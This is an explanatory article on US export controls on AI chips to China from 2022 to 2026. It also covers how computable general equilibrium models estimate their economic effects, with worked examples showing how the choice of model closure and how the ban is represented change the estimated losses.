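# Estimating the economy-wide effects of AI-chip export controls with computable general equilibrium models, and how model closure changes the answer

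## Chip export controls and the models used to study them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models in data centres. American companies such as Nvidia design most of these chips and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them, so the restrictions affect several economies. Economists often estimate the effects with a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, a system of equations for all the markets of one or more economies. The modeller fits the equations to data from a base year and solves them again after a shock. The difference between the two solutions is the estimated effect.

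The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen built the first computable general equilibrium model in 1960, and governments now use these models routinely for tariffs, trade agreements and carbon taxes. The results depend on the data, assumptions about behaviour, and the closure, which is the modeller's choice of which variables to hold fixed. Two people with the same data and equations can report very different costs for the same ban if they choose different closures.

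### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau, an agency of the US Commerce Department, created one control category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China. Most applications faced a "presumption of denial", which meant that officials would refuse unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. The same rule covered equipment for making advanced chips, help from Americans to Chinese plants that make such chips, and parts for Chinese supercomputers. The controls therefore restricted both finished chips and chip-making machines from the start, and a simulation that simply bans "semiconductors" matches neither restriction.

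Export law normally governs goods that leave a country's own territory, but the US foreign direct product rule also covers foreign-made chips that never enter the United States, such as those flown from Taiwan to Shanghai. The rule applies if the seller knows that the chip is going to China and the chip either is the direct product of specified American technology or software or comes from a plant that is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American software or machines, so the rule reaches almost all AI chips. Customs data record a shipment from Taiwan to China as trade between those two economies, so a model that simulates the controls as a shock to US exports alone would miss it.

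The 2022 test measured a chip's processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a second package of rules. These expanded the range of controlled chips, according to the law firm Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). Because the new rules dropped the link-speed test, they covered both of Nvidia's substitutes.

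In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and added controls on some model weights, the learned parameters of an AI system. The rule hardly operated, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

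Policy towards China had loosened in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers for use in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued in a bureau statement that controlled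 H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Only exports from the United States get the lenient review. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, and an American laboratory must test samples of each batch before export, so the legal route from Taiwan to China crosses the Pacific twice. The US government collects a charge during this detour, but sources disagree about whether it applies to the sale price or the customs value. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes the charge as 25% of the proceeds, while a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), describes a 25% tariff on eligible chips when they enter the United States. The tariff version fits the legal record better, because the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy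 for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes a parallel increase in US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns remote access to computing power across borders. The Bureau had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's summary. Now a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 units per chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for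 AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

As of December 2026, American law permits some H200 sales to China, but there is little trade. The Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies requested, according to congressional records in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping. Beijing has limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and AsiaOne put the stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at around 600,000. Attributing all the missing trade to American controls in a model would therefore overstate their effect.

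The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its January rule would add 28.3 hours of paperwork. Estimates of the cost to whole economies have to come from other sources.

### The parts of a CGE model

Every CGE model starts from a *social accounting matrix*, a square table of all payments in an economy during one year. Industries, products, types of worker, household groups, government, investment and foreign trade each have a row for receipts and a column for payments. Each row total must equal the matching column total. Most multi-country studies take their tables from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) at Purdue University. GTAP reconciles national accounts with trade, tariff and transport data, and maintains a standard model that uses the tables.

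The table records what happened in one year. Equations have to supply what would happen at other prices. On the production side, a typical industry combines capital $K$ and labour $L$ with a constant elasticity of substitution $s$:

$$Q = A\left[\alpha K^{(s-1)/s} + (1-\alpha)L^{(s-1)/s}\right]^{s/(s-1)}$$

Materials and components usually enter in fixed proportions to output. If firms minimise costs, with $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of capital services, the ratio they choose is

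$$\frac{K}{L} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{w}{r}\right)^{s}$$

*Calibration* means choosing the parameters so that the model reproduces the base year exactly. Suppose an industry paid 60 to capital and 40 to labour, and all base-year prices are set to 1, so that $K/L = 1.5$. The equation then gives $\alpha = 0.6$ if $s = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.69$ if $s = 0.5$. Both versions fit the data perfectly, but if wages then rise by 10% relative to the price of capital, capital per worker rises by 10% in the first version and by about 5% in the second. One year of data can determine $\alpha$ for a given $s$, but it contains no information about $s$ itself. Modellers take such elasticities from separate statistical studies or from convention, and a perfect fit to the base year is no evidence that they chose well.

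Trade needs a further assumption. In the data, countries import and export the same product at the same time, which makes no sense if the versions are identical. Paul Armington, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, proposed in 1969 to treat the same good from different countries as imperfect substitutes. For a Chinese buyer choosing between Taiwanese and Korean electronics, at prices $P_T$ and $P_K$, the ratio of quantities is

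$$\frac{M_T}{M_K} = \left(\frac{\delta_T}{\delta_K}\cdot\frac{P_K}{P_T}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where calibration sets the weights $\delta$ and $\sigma$ is the *Armington elasticity*, a measure of how readily buyers switch between sources. If the Taiwanese price rises by 10%, the ratio falls by 17% when $\sigma = 2$ and by 32% when $\sigma = 4$. Much of the estimated harm from a trade restriction hangs on this one number, since a buyer who switches easily loses little.

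If a trade flow was zero in the base year, the equation gives it a weight of zero, and no price change can make it positive. This matters for chips because a table for any year before 2026 has no H200s travelling from Taiwan through an American laboratory to China, so a model calibrated to it will never produce that flow.

Under *market clearing*, the price of each product and each type of labour and capital adjusts until supply equals demand. Households spend or save what they earn, and competitive firms earn only the normal return on capital. Doubling every price and every income would leave all quantities unchanged, so the model can determine only relative prices. The modeller therefore fixes one price, the *numeraire*, and measures the others against it. In the standard GTAP model, the numeraire is a world average of the prices of labour, capital and other primary factors. If a study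 reports a 5% rise in chip prices, the rise is relative to the numeraire and is not a forecast of the price in dollars.

A *static* model does all this twice, once without the policy and once with it, and contains no path between the two. A *recursive dynamic* model solves year by year. Investment in one year adds to the capital stock of the next,

$$K_{t+1} = (1-d)K_t + I_t,$$

with $d$ the rate of depreciation. The modeller first projects a *baseline*, the path of the economy without the policy, and reports the policy's effect as a deviation from it. A 1% loss of GDP by 2035 in such a study usually means an economy that has grown, but ends 1% smaller than it would have been. People in these models do not look ahead. A Chinese company that stockpiles chips because it expects a ban next year needs a different class of model, in which households and firms plan over time.

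### One chip sale in the accounts

In this example, a Chinese data centre buys one AI chip for $30,000, shipped directly from Taiwan as it would have been before the controls. The split below is invented for illustration and leaves out freight and taxes.

| Country's table | Account that pays | Account that receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Investment | Electronics | $30,000 |
| China | Electronics | Imports from Taiwan | $30,000 |
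| Taiwan | Exports to China | Electronics industry | $30,000 |
| Taiwan | Electronics industry | Labour | $3,000 |
| Taiwan | Electronics industry | Capital | $5,000 |
| Taiwan | Electronics industry | Local materials and services | $3,000 |
| Taiwan | Electronics industry | Memory imports from South Korea | $4,000 |
| Taiwan | Electronics industry | Design imports from the US | $15,000 |
| United States | Exports to Taiwan | Design services | $15,000 |
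| United States | Design services | Labour | $5,000 |
| United States | Design services | Capital | $10,000 |

The chip is equipment for a data centre, so it is recorded in China's table as investment, and Chinese or foreign savings must pay for it. The $30,000 ultimately becomes wages and profits: $11,000 in Taiwan, $4,000 in South Korea and $15,000 in the United States.

The last figure is the least reliable. Nvidia pays TSMC to make the chip rather than selling it the design, then sells the chip under its own name and keeps the margin, while the chip ships from Taiwan to China. If the trade data record only the shipment, the $15,000 is counted in Taiwan's electronics industry and ends up as Taiwanese capital income. A model calibrated to those data will attribute most of the damage from an American ban to Taiwan and find almost no cost to the United States. Changing the elasticities cannot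 correct this, because the baseline data assign the income to the wrong country.

Other routes change the entries again. Under the January 2026 arrangement, the chip appears as a US import and then a US export, and a 25% tariff on a customs value of $30,000 would add $7,500 to the US government's account. If the Chinese company rents computing time in Malaysia instead, Malaysia imports the chip and China imports a computing service.

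### Real GDP, real income and equivalent variation

Studies of export controls report their results using different measures, and one measure can show an effect when another shows none. *Real GDP* measures the volume of goods and services that a country produces, valued at constant prices. *Real income* measures what the country's earnings can buy. The two diverge when the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports, change.

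A hypothetical country produces 100 units of its own good, keeps 80 and trades the other 20 for 20 units of imports. A foreign ban then stops it from selling to its best customer, and its export price falls by 10% relative to the import price. It still produces 100 units, so real GDP has not changed, but its 20 units of exports now buy only 18 units of imports. Real income is down by 2.0% at the old prices, or by 2.2% when measured by what the old basket would now cost.

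*Equivalent variation* removes that ambiguity by asking the household directly, so to speak. It is the sum of money that would have changed the household's welfare as much as the policy did, had prices stayed where they were:

$$EV = e(p^0, u^1) - e(p^0, u^0)$$

Here $e(p,u)$ is the least spending that reaches welfare level $u$ at prices $p$, and 0 and 1 mark the situations before and after the policy. If the household always spends 80% of its income on the home good and 20% on imports, the loss in the example is 2.1 on an income of 100. The standard GTAP model reports this measure in millions of dollars and includes government spending and saving in welfare, along with private consumption.

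A study can find that a chip ban leaves Taiwan's GDP nearly unchanged even if people in Taiwan are worse off. One study's GDP figure is therefore not comparable with another's equivalent variation, because they measure different things. None of the three includes the intended benefit of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2022 rule by citing China's military modernisation, which a CGE model does not represent.

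### Beyond a count of lost sales

The simplest estimate of what the controls cost the United States is the revenue its companies forgo. Nvidia's forgone revenue of $2.4 billion in one quarter is equivalent to $9.6 billion a year, or about 0.03% of an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Part of that revenue would not have been American income, because TSMC and the memory makers take a share. More importantly, the estimate assumes that the chips, factory time and engineers have no other use.

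In 2026, demand for AI chips plainly exceeds supply. According to an S&P Global Market Intelligence analysis cited by ABC News, manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand for AI. The January rule is based on the same assumption, since it requires exporters to certify that sales to China take no supply from American buyers. If other customers buy every chip that China cannot have, at a 5% lower price, the annual loss is $480 million rather than $9.6 billion. If demand were weak, factories would be partly idle and the loss would be closer to $9.6 billion.

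A CGE model includes this kind of adjustment and the changes that happen elsewhere. Chinese data centres pay more for less computing power. Chinese chip makers gain customers and draw engineers and capital away from other industries, whose output falls. South Korean firms sell memory to whichever companies make the chips. These changes feed back into wages, exchange rates and the terms of trade. A tally of one company's sales leaves out all of these effects.

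Models this broad represent the product crudely. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published CGE study that isolates AI chips; existing simulations model semiconductors as a group, or all electronics. Version 11 of the GTAP database divides each economy into 65 sectors, one of which combines AI chips with phones, laptops, cameras and watches. When a model with this sector bans Taiwanese electronics, Chinese buyers replace them with electronics from South Korea or Vietnam to the extent the Armington elasticity allows, so the model in effect lets phones substitute for AI chips. Scaling the result down in proportion to the value of the AI chips does not correct this, because the elasticity describes the average electronic product, which has far closer substitutes than an H200 does.

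## What a closure is, and one shock worked under four closures

### Counting equations and unknowns

Even perfect data on AI chips would not settle what an embargo costs. A CGE model has more variables than equations, and the modeller has to make up the difference. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how. A country makes one good from capital $K$, labour $L$ and imported AI chips $M$:

$$Q = K^{0.40}L^{0.55}M^{0.05}$$

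In the base year, the economy produces 100 units of the good and imports 5 units of chips at a price of 1. Its GDP is output minus imported inputs, or 95, of which workers earn 55 and the owners of capital 40. Only proportional changes matter, so capital and labour are measured in units that make the equation yield 100. The good is the numeraire, so its price is always 1.

Competitive firms buy each input until the last unit adds to output exactly what it costs. That gives three more equations, for the real wage $w$, the return on capital $r$ and the price of chips $P_M$:

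$$w = 0.55\,\frac{Q}{L}, \qquad r = 0.40\,\frac{Q}{K}, \qquad P_M = 0.05\,\frac{Q}{M}$$

The model now has four equations and seven unknowns ($Q$, $K$, $L$, $M$, $w$, $r$ and $P_M$), so the modeller has to fix the values of three. The *closure* is the list of variables the modeller fixes so that the model has as many unknowns as equations. Economists call the fixed variables *exogenous* and the ones the model solves for *endogenous*.

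In full-size models, the user must fix far more variables. *ORANI-G* (Horridge 2000) documents a teaching version of ORANI, a model of the Australian economy that dates from the late 1970s. The teaching version has 179 variables and 132 equations, so the user must fix 47 variables. Each of these variables may cover every industry at once. With 23 commodities and 22 industries, the model expands to about 25,000 separate variables and 17,000 equations, which leaves about 8,000 values for the user to set. Most of these are uncontroversial, such as tax rates, the state of technology and the foreign prices of imports.

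The controversial ones fill gaps in the theory. ORANI-G has no theory of how many people want to work at a given wage, so the user must fix either the wage or employment. It also has no theory of how much the country spends in total, so the user faces a similar choice about consumption, investment and the trade balance.

Lemelin (2017) stressed in *Current Account Balances, Exchange Rates, and Fundamental Properties of Walrasian CGE World* that fixing the right number of variables does not guarantee a usable closure. Suppose the modeller of the chip economy fixes the wage, the return on capital and the chip price at their base values. That makes three fixed variables, as required, but the exponents 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 add up to 1, so doubling all inputs doubles output, and firms break even at any size. The model then cannot determine whether the economy produces 100 or 100,000, so at least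 one quantity has to be set outside the model.

In an ordinary year, a small importer takes the chip price from the world market and chooses how many chips to buy, so $P_M$ is exogenous and $M$ is endogenous. To simulate an embargo that halves imports, the modeller does a *closure swap*, fixing $M$ at 2.5 and letting the price rise. Somebody collects the gap between the new and old prices as a scarcity rent. The modeller must also choose whether to fix capital or its return, and whether to fix employment or the wage.

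### Sen's surplus equation

The debate about closure began with a model that had one equation too many. Léon Walras, who founded general equilibrium theory, had already realised in 1874 that his system could not accommodate investment decided independently of saving, according to Zalai and Révész (2016), in *The issue of macroeconomic closure revisited and extended*. In 1963 the economist Amartya Sen worked out the problem for an economy with one product, no government and no foreign trade. *Computable General Equilibrium Models*, a chapter on closures, gives a version with seven equations, which in the notation used above are:

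$$Q = f(L,K), \qquad w = \frac{\partial f}{\partial L}, \qquad Q = wL + rK, \qquad I = s_W\,wL + s_R\,rK$$

$$I = \bar I, \qquad L = \bar L, \qquad K = \bar K$$

Workers save a share $s_W$ of their income, and owners of capital save a share $s_R$ of theirs. A bar marks a value set outside the model. The six unknowns are output, labour, capital, investment, the wage and the return on capital.

Full employment of labour and capital determines output. The marginal product of labour determines the wage, and the owners of capital get the rest. The two saving rates then determine total saving, and investment must equal it. If firms or a government have already decided on a different amount of investment, the system has no solution.

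In the chapter's numerical example, output is 100, with wages of 60 and profits of 40. Workers save a quarter of their income and owners save half, so total saving is 15 + 20 = 35, which equals investment. If planned investment rises by 10%, to 38.5, saving must rise by 3.5, and Sen's closures differ in where that extra saving comes from.

The neoclassical closure drops the investment plan. Saving determines investment, so investment stays at 35 unless households decide to save more, and output stays at 100. The closure rests on the belief that interest rates move until firms borrow exactly what households want to lend. The model does not include this mechanism, because it has no interest rate or financial market.

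Keynesians give up full employment instead. In their view investment creates the income out of which people save. The economy saves 35% of its output, so output has to reach 110 before saving reaches 38.5. With capital fixed, that takes 17% more workers, who must have been unemployed. (The chapter's results table lists 117.2 as the volume of GDP in this case, but that figure is the value of output after a 6.6% price rise; the volume is 110.)

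A third closure, named after the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, keeps output and employment unchanged and drops the rule that the wage equals labour's marginal product. Prices rise faster than wages, so income moves from workers to owners, who save a larger share of it. Wages must fall from 60 to 46 and profits rise from 40 to 54 before saving reaches 38.5, so workers lose 23% of their income to finance 3.5 of investment. Using this closure means assuming that bargaining and pricing power determine the split between wages and profits, while technology determines only the total.

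Leif Johansen's closure keeps full employment, marginal-product wages and the investment plan, and adds a fiscal variable to the saving equation. For example, if the government taxed wages by 4.67 and saved the revenue, workers would consume 3.5 less and save 1.17 less, so total saving would be 3.5 higher. This closure suits an economy whose government actively manages demand. The Open University's *Macro Closure*, a lesson on CGE modelling, gives Johansen's name to a variant in which the household saving rate adjusts, with the same effect on consumption.

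Lemelin pointed out that Sen had to delete an equation, whereas today's models usually have too few, so the user adds constraints. The economic choice is the same either way. Choosing a closure became a practical matter in the late 1970s, when Lance Taylor and Frank Lysy wondered why policy experiments in their model of Brazil changed the price level a great deal but output hardly at all. They simplified the model and traced the pattern to its closure.

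How much the choice of closure matters depends on the question. Adelman and Robinson (1987), in *Macroeconomic Adjustment and Income Distribution*, ran a single model of Brazil and of South Korea under several closures. The choice of closure barely changed the distribution of income between rich and poor households, but it greatly changed the split between wages and profits. In a study of a chip embargo, some results could therefore depend on the closure much more than others.

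### Half the chips

Having only one industry limits the chip economy model less than it might seem. Zalai and Révész compared a one-sector model with a multi-sector model calibrated to the same statistics. Under the same closure, variables moved in similar directions in both models and, somewhat less reliably, by similar amounts. The multi-sector results were more realistic, so the one-sector model is best used to show mechanisms.

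Chip imports now fall from 5 to 2.5. Investment follows saving in all four versions below, so every difference between their results comes from the markets for labour and capital.

With *capital and employment fixed*, only chips change, so output is multiplied by $0.5^{0.05} = 0.966$ and falls to 96.6. Imports fall by 2.5 units to 2.5, so GDP at base prices is 96.6 − 2.5 = 94.1, which is 0.95% below the initial 95.

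*Capital and the real wage fixed.* Since $w = 0.55\,Q/L$, a constant wage forces employment to fall in proportion to output. With primes for values after the shock,

$$\frac{Q'}{Q} = \left(\frac{Q'}{Q}\right)^{0.55} \times 0.5^{0.05}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{Q'}{Q} = 0.5^{0.05/0.45} = 0.926$$

GDP is 92.6 − 2.5 = 90.1, a loss of 5.2%.

With *employment and the return on capital fixed*, capital falls in proportion to output, and the same algebra gives $0.5^{0.05/0.60} = 0.944$. GDP falls 3.3%, to 91.9.

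With *the real wage and the return on capital fixed*, labour and capital shrink with output. Their exponents add up to 0.95, so output falls to $0.5^{0.05/0.05} = 0.5$ of its original level, or 50. GDP falls to 47.5, a loss of 50%.

| Fixed besides chip imports | GDP at base prices | Employment | Capital | Real wage | Return on capital | Chip price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, employment | −0.95% | 0 | 0 | −3.4% | −3.4% | 1.93 |
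| Capital, real wage | −5.2% | −7.4% | 0 | 0 | −7.4% | 1.85 |
| Return on capital, employment | −3.3% | 0 | −5.6% | −5.6% | 0 | 1.89 |
| Return on capital, real wage | −50% | −50% | −50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The production function, the data and the embargo are identical in every row, yet the largest loss is more than fifty times the smallest.

GDP can overstate residents' losses when capital leaves the country. With the return on capital fixed, GDP falls 3.3%, and capital that used to earn 2.2 a year moves abroad. If residents own that capital and earn the same return abroad, GDP plus those foreign earnings is 94.1, which is 0.9% below the base year and about the same loss as when capital cannot move. With the wage fixed, GDP falls 5.2%, and workers who lose their jobs have no comparable income to replace their wages. The 5.2% is therefore a real loss to residents, apart from any value they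 place on their free time, whereas much of the 3.3% may be production that has moved elsewhere.

### How a 5% input halves the economy

Output falls by 50%, even though chips make up only 5% of costs, because each cut in output leads to another. The missing chips first reduce output by 3.4%. This makes labour and capital less productive, but their prices cannot fall, so firms cut their use of both by 3.4%. That lowers output again, which makes the remaining workers and machines less productive. Measured in logarithms, each round is 95% as large as the one before, and together the rounds cut output by exactly half. If the quantity of either labour or capital had been fixed, its price would have fallen and the process would have stopped early.

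With wages and capital returns both fixed, the chip price in the table stays at 1 even though half the chips have disappeared. A unit of output sells for 1 and costs 0.40 in capital, 0.55 in labour and 0.05 in chips, which leaves no profit, so a firm can pay more for chips only if it pays less for something else. In the other three closures, wages or capital returns fall, and firms use the savings to bid the chip price up until it nearly doubles. With both fixed, any firm that paid more than 1 for chips would lose money and close. Firms close until the remaining firms want only 2.5 units of chips at the old price.

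ORANI's users had a milder version of this problem. Horridge, Powell and Wilcoxen, in *Constraining Output Responses in Long-run Closures of ORANI*, found that output in exporting industries, mainly in mining, could respond enormously to a shock once capital was free to move. Agriculture did not respond this way because the amount of land is fixed. They looked for a remedy in the industries' supply curves, which amounts to restoring a scarce input that the closure had removed.

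### Closure, parameters, functional form and shock

Several things can change a model's result, and published studies do not always make clear which one is responsible. The exponent 0.05 is a parameter, determined by the base-year data. The functional form is Cobb–Douglas, which fixes the elasticity of substitution between chips and everything else at 1. The shock is the halving of imports.

If capital and employment stay fixed and only the production function changes, so that the elasticity of substitution between chips and the bundle of capital and labour is 0.5, the loss of GDP rises from 0.95% to 2.4%. If firms cannot substitute at all, the loss is 50%, the same as when both factor prices were fixed. Without substitution, half the workers and machines add nothing to output, so the price of labour and capital falls to zero and chips absorb the whole value of output, at a price of 20. With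 fixed factor prices, the chip price stays at 1. Two studies could therefore report the same loss for different reasons, and a reader could tell which reason applied from the chip price.

The choice of closure also matters when the shock is small. If imports fall by 10% instead of 50%, the four losses, in the order of the table, are 0.03%, 0.7%, 0.4% and 10%. The loss with a fixed wage is about five times the loss with fixed employment when imports fall by half, and 26 times when they fall by 10%. The ratio rises because a chip at the margin is worth what it costs, so doing without a few takes almost nothing off GDP, while each lost job removes all of that worker's output.

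### One year and ten years

Modellers usually justify a closure by the time span they have in mind. In a static model, they set that span by deciding what has had time to adjust.

ORANI's standard short-run closure fixes capital stocks and the real wage because new plant takes time to install and wages take time to renegotiate. Horridge puts the short run at one to three years and cites econometric evidence for about two. His long-run closure, which represents 10 or 20 years, fixes industries' rates of return and total employment, and lets capital stocks and the wage adjust. The short-run and long-run closures give the losses of 5.2% and 3.3%, respectively.

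Users of the GTAP model normally fix total capital and employment in each region and let both move between industries. With only one industry, this closure gives the 0.95% loss. Corong, Hertel and colleagues (2017), in *The Standard GTAP Model, Version 7*, concede that it is hard to name a length of run in which capital can change industries but not grow or shrink in total, since office buildings can change tenants quickly but a chip plant cannot become a shipyard. They leave the closure to the user and mention a fixed wage as an option for the short run. An ORANI-style study and a GTAP-style study of the same embargo could therefore report losses of 5.2% and 0.95% even with identical assumptions about chips.

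Fixed capital is a safe assumption for the first year of an actual embargo, but it is less clear whether to assume a fixed wage or full employment. Contracts and habit keep employers from cutting pay, which favours a fixed wage, since full employment requires a real pay cut of 3.4%. But if real wages normally rise by 4% a year, freezing them for one year is enough. Data centres also employ few people, and engineers who lose work there may find other jobs quickly. An economy like China's probably falls between the two versions, and closer to full employment if the labour market is tight.

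After ten years, a fixed wage is much harder to defend, unless the country has a large reserve of people willing to work at the going rate. The main choice is then how to treat capital. A fixed return assumes that investors can take their money elsewhere, which describes a small open economy such as Singapore better than China, where the state restricts capital flows. It also assumes that ten years is long enough for the capital stock to adjust. If investment drops at once to its new long-run level and capital wears out at 5% a year, only 40% of the adjustment has happened after a decade, compared with 89% at a rate of 20%, which is closer to the rate for computer equipment. Capital therefore adjusts sooner to an embargo that mainly affects server farms than to one that mainly affects factory buildings.

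Fixing both factor prices makes sense for a place that workers and investors can easily leave and that is too small to affect wages or returns elsewhere. No national economy meets these conditions over any period, but a district that depends on data centres could. If half its chips stopped coming, it could lose half its business within ten years.

The example treats chips as a material that firms use up within the year, but real data centres keep them for several years, which distorts the example's comparison between years. If chips last five years and the country has always bought the same number, one year of halved imports reduces the working stock by 10%. Output then falls by 1.2% in the first year with capital and the wage fixed. If imports stay halved, the stock is down by half after five years, and output is eventually 5.6% lower under the long-run closure. The larger loss now comes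 in the long run, whereas in the original example it came in the short run. If purchases have instead doubled every year, the newest chips make up just over half the stock, and a year of halved imports removes 26% of it, so more of the damage comes early.

Dynamic models can avoid a sudden switch between closures by letting the real wage respond gradually to unemployment. In such a model, an embargo reduces employment at first and real wages later. The modeller still has to specify how fast wages respond.

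### Whether a closure can be wrong

A closure can be wrong, not just poorly suited to a question. Horridge writes that there is "not a unique natural or correct closure", which is reasonable in the manual for a model that many people will use for different purposes, but modellers sometimes stretch this into the claim that closures are never wrong.

Another closure for the chip economy fixes chip imports at 2.5, fixes both the quantity of capital and its return, and leaves employment and the wage free. The model has as many equations as unknowns, and it has a solution. Since $r = 0.40\,Q/K$, fixing $r$ and $K$ holds output at 100, and producing that much with half the chips requires more labour. Under this closure, the embargo therefore raises employment by 6.5% and GDP at base prices by 2.6%.

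Sen's Keynesian closure gives the same numbers, so this result is not simply a blunder. If investment is fixed and households save a fixed share of their income, output has to stay at 100 to generate the necessary saving, and firms replace the missing chips with unemployed workers at a real wage 6.1% lower. Lemelin asks whether modellers can implement one closure by fixing different sets of variables, and here they can. Part of the growth appears only because it is measured at base-year prices. If foreign sellers collect the higher chip price, the country pays as much for 2.5 units as it used to pay for 5, and its residents' total income is still 95.

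Something like this could happen in a deep slump with spending held steady, but not in an economy near full employment, where the extra workers do not exist. The closure is false for an economy near full employment, just as a wrong tax rate would be. The fixed-wage version, with its loss of 5.2%, also produces unemployment, but there the cause is that labour costs too much relative to what it can produce with fewer chips. More spending would not bring those jobs back at the same real wage. People sometimes call both versions "Keynesian", which hides the fact that they predict opposite changes in employment.

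A deeper reason to think that closures can be right or wrong is that they imply assumptions about behaviour. Dewatripont and Michel (1987), in *On closure rules, homogeneity and dynamics in applied general equilibrium models*, traced the closure problem to such assumptions, which modellers leave implicit. In the labour market, fixing the wage assumes that any number of people will work at that wage and none for less, which is an infinite elasticity of labour supply. Fixing employment assumes an elasticity of zero. If the modeller adds a labour supply equation with an elasticity of 0.5 to the chip economy, the loss of GDP with capital fixed is 1.7%. Labour economists can estimate this elasticity, so evidence can show that a labour market closure is wrong.

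Modellers still have to decide what determines investment, and the elasticity may be different in an embargo from what it was in the ordinary years that supplied the data. Bill Gibson argued in 2008 that models which follow many separate agents over time could do without a closure rule, according to the survey in *Computable General Equilibrium Models*. The multi-country models that economists use for trade restrictions do not work that way. The same survey describes a 1996 proposal by Abdelkhalek and Martens that modellers with no prior information about which closure fits should put upper and lower bounds on the results under each one. For the first-year labour market in the chip example, with imports halved and investment following saving, the bounds on the loss of GDP would be 0.95% and 5.2%.

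## How an export ban is written into a model

An export ban limits a quantity, but in a standard trade model buyers choose quantities based on prices, and governments influence those choices through taxes. The modeller therefore has to translate the ban into something the equations can use. Economists have represented bans as a tariff, a cost that destroys part of each shipment, a closure swap that fixes the trade flow, or the removal of some products from the market. All four methods can take the same number of chips away from the target country and still produce different estimates of the cost, mainly because they differ in where the money from higher chip prices goes.

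### A tax that cuts trade as much as the ban

In the model, halving chip imports while holding capital and employment fixed raises the chip price from 1 to 1.93. A 93% tax on imported chips would therefore also halve imports, and this rate is called the ban's *tariff equivalent*.

A researcher who knows only how far trade fell needs an elasticity to find the tax. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, estimated that US controls introduced between 2020 and 2023 reduced American chip exports to China by 21.6%. They converted this into an export tax $t$ with

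$$t = -\frac{\Delta X / X}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta X/X$ is the proportional change in exports and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which exports fall when a tax adds 1% to the price. With $\varepsilon = 5$, a common value for manufactured goods, the controls are equivalent to a tax of 4.3%. The figure is 7.2% with an elasticity of 3 and 3.1% with an elasticity of 7.

This formula is a straight-line approximation, which is adequate for a 21.6% fall but not for a ban. At an elasticity of 5, it implies that a 20% tax would end all exports. If the elasticity stays constant along the demand curve, a 20% tax removes only 60% of exports, and no finite tax removes all of them. The average also hides differences between products, as Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge. A 4.3% tax is too low for an AI chip that needs a licence its maker cannot get, and too high for an older chip that anyone may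 sell.

A fixed tax also stops matching a ban when the importing economy grows. Suppose labour and capital in the chip economy both double. Under a constant 93% tax, chip imports double too, from 2.5 units to 5, which is as many as the country bought before the embargo. If the embargo still allows only 2.5 units, the chip price rises to 3.73 and the equivalent tax is 273%. Because demand for AI chips is growing so fast, a modeller who calculates the tax once and keeps it fixed will soon be simulating a much weaker policy.

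### Chips that melt on the way

The second way to write the ban into a model is as an *iceberg cost*, where part of each shipment "melts" on the way and the exporter has to send more than one unit for one to arrive. If 1.93 chips must leave Taiwan for each chip that reaches China, the delivered price is 1.93 times the price in Taiwan, and Chinese imports fall by half, as they do under the tax. Nobody collects revenue, because the extra money pays for the chips lost in transit.

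Iceberg costs suit obstacles that use up real resources, such as a longer route or an additional laboratory test. They are a poor way to model a ban because the exporter's factories still make the chips that are lost in transit. In the example, the factories must make 4.83 chips to deliver 2.5, so their output falls by only 3.4% even though deliveries fall by half. When buyers respond more strongly to price, a smaller iceberg cost halves deliveries and fewer chips are lost. With a demand elasticity of 4, factory output falls by 41%, which is closer to the 50% fall in deliveries but still too small. A study that uses this method can therefore underestimate the damage to the exporting country's chip industry.

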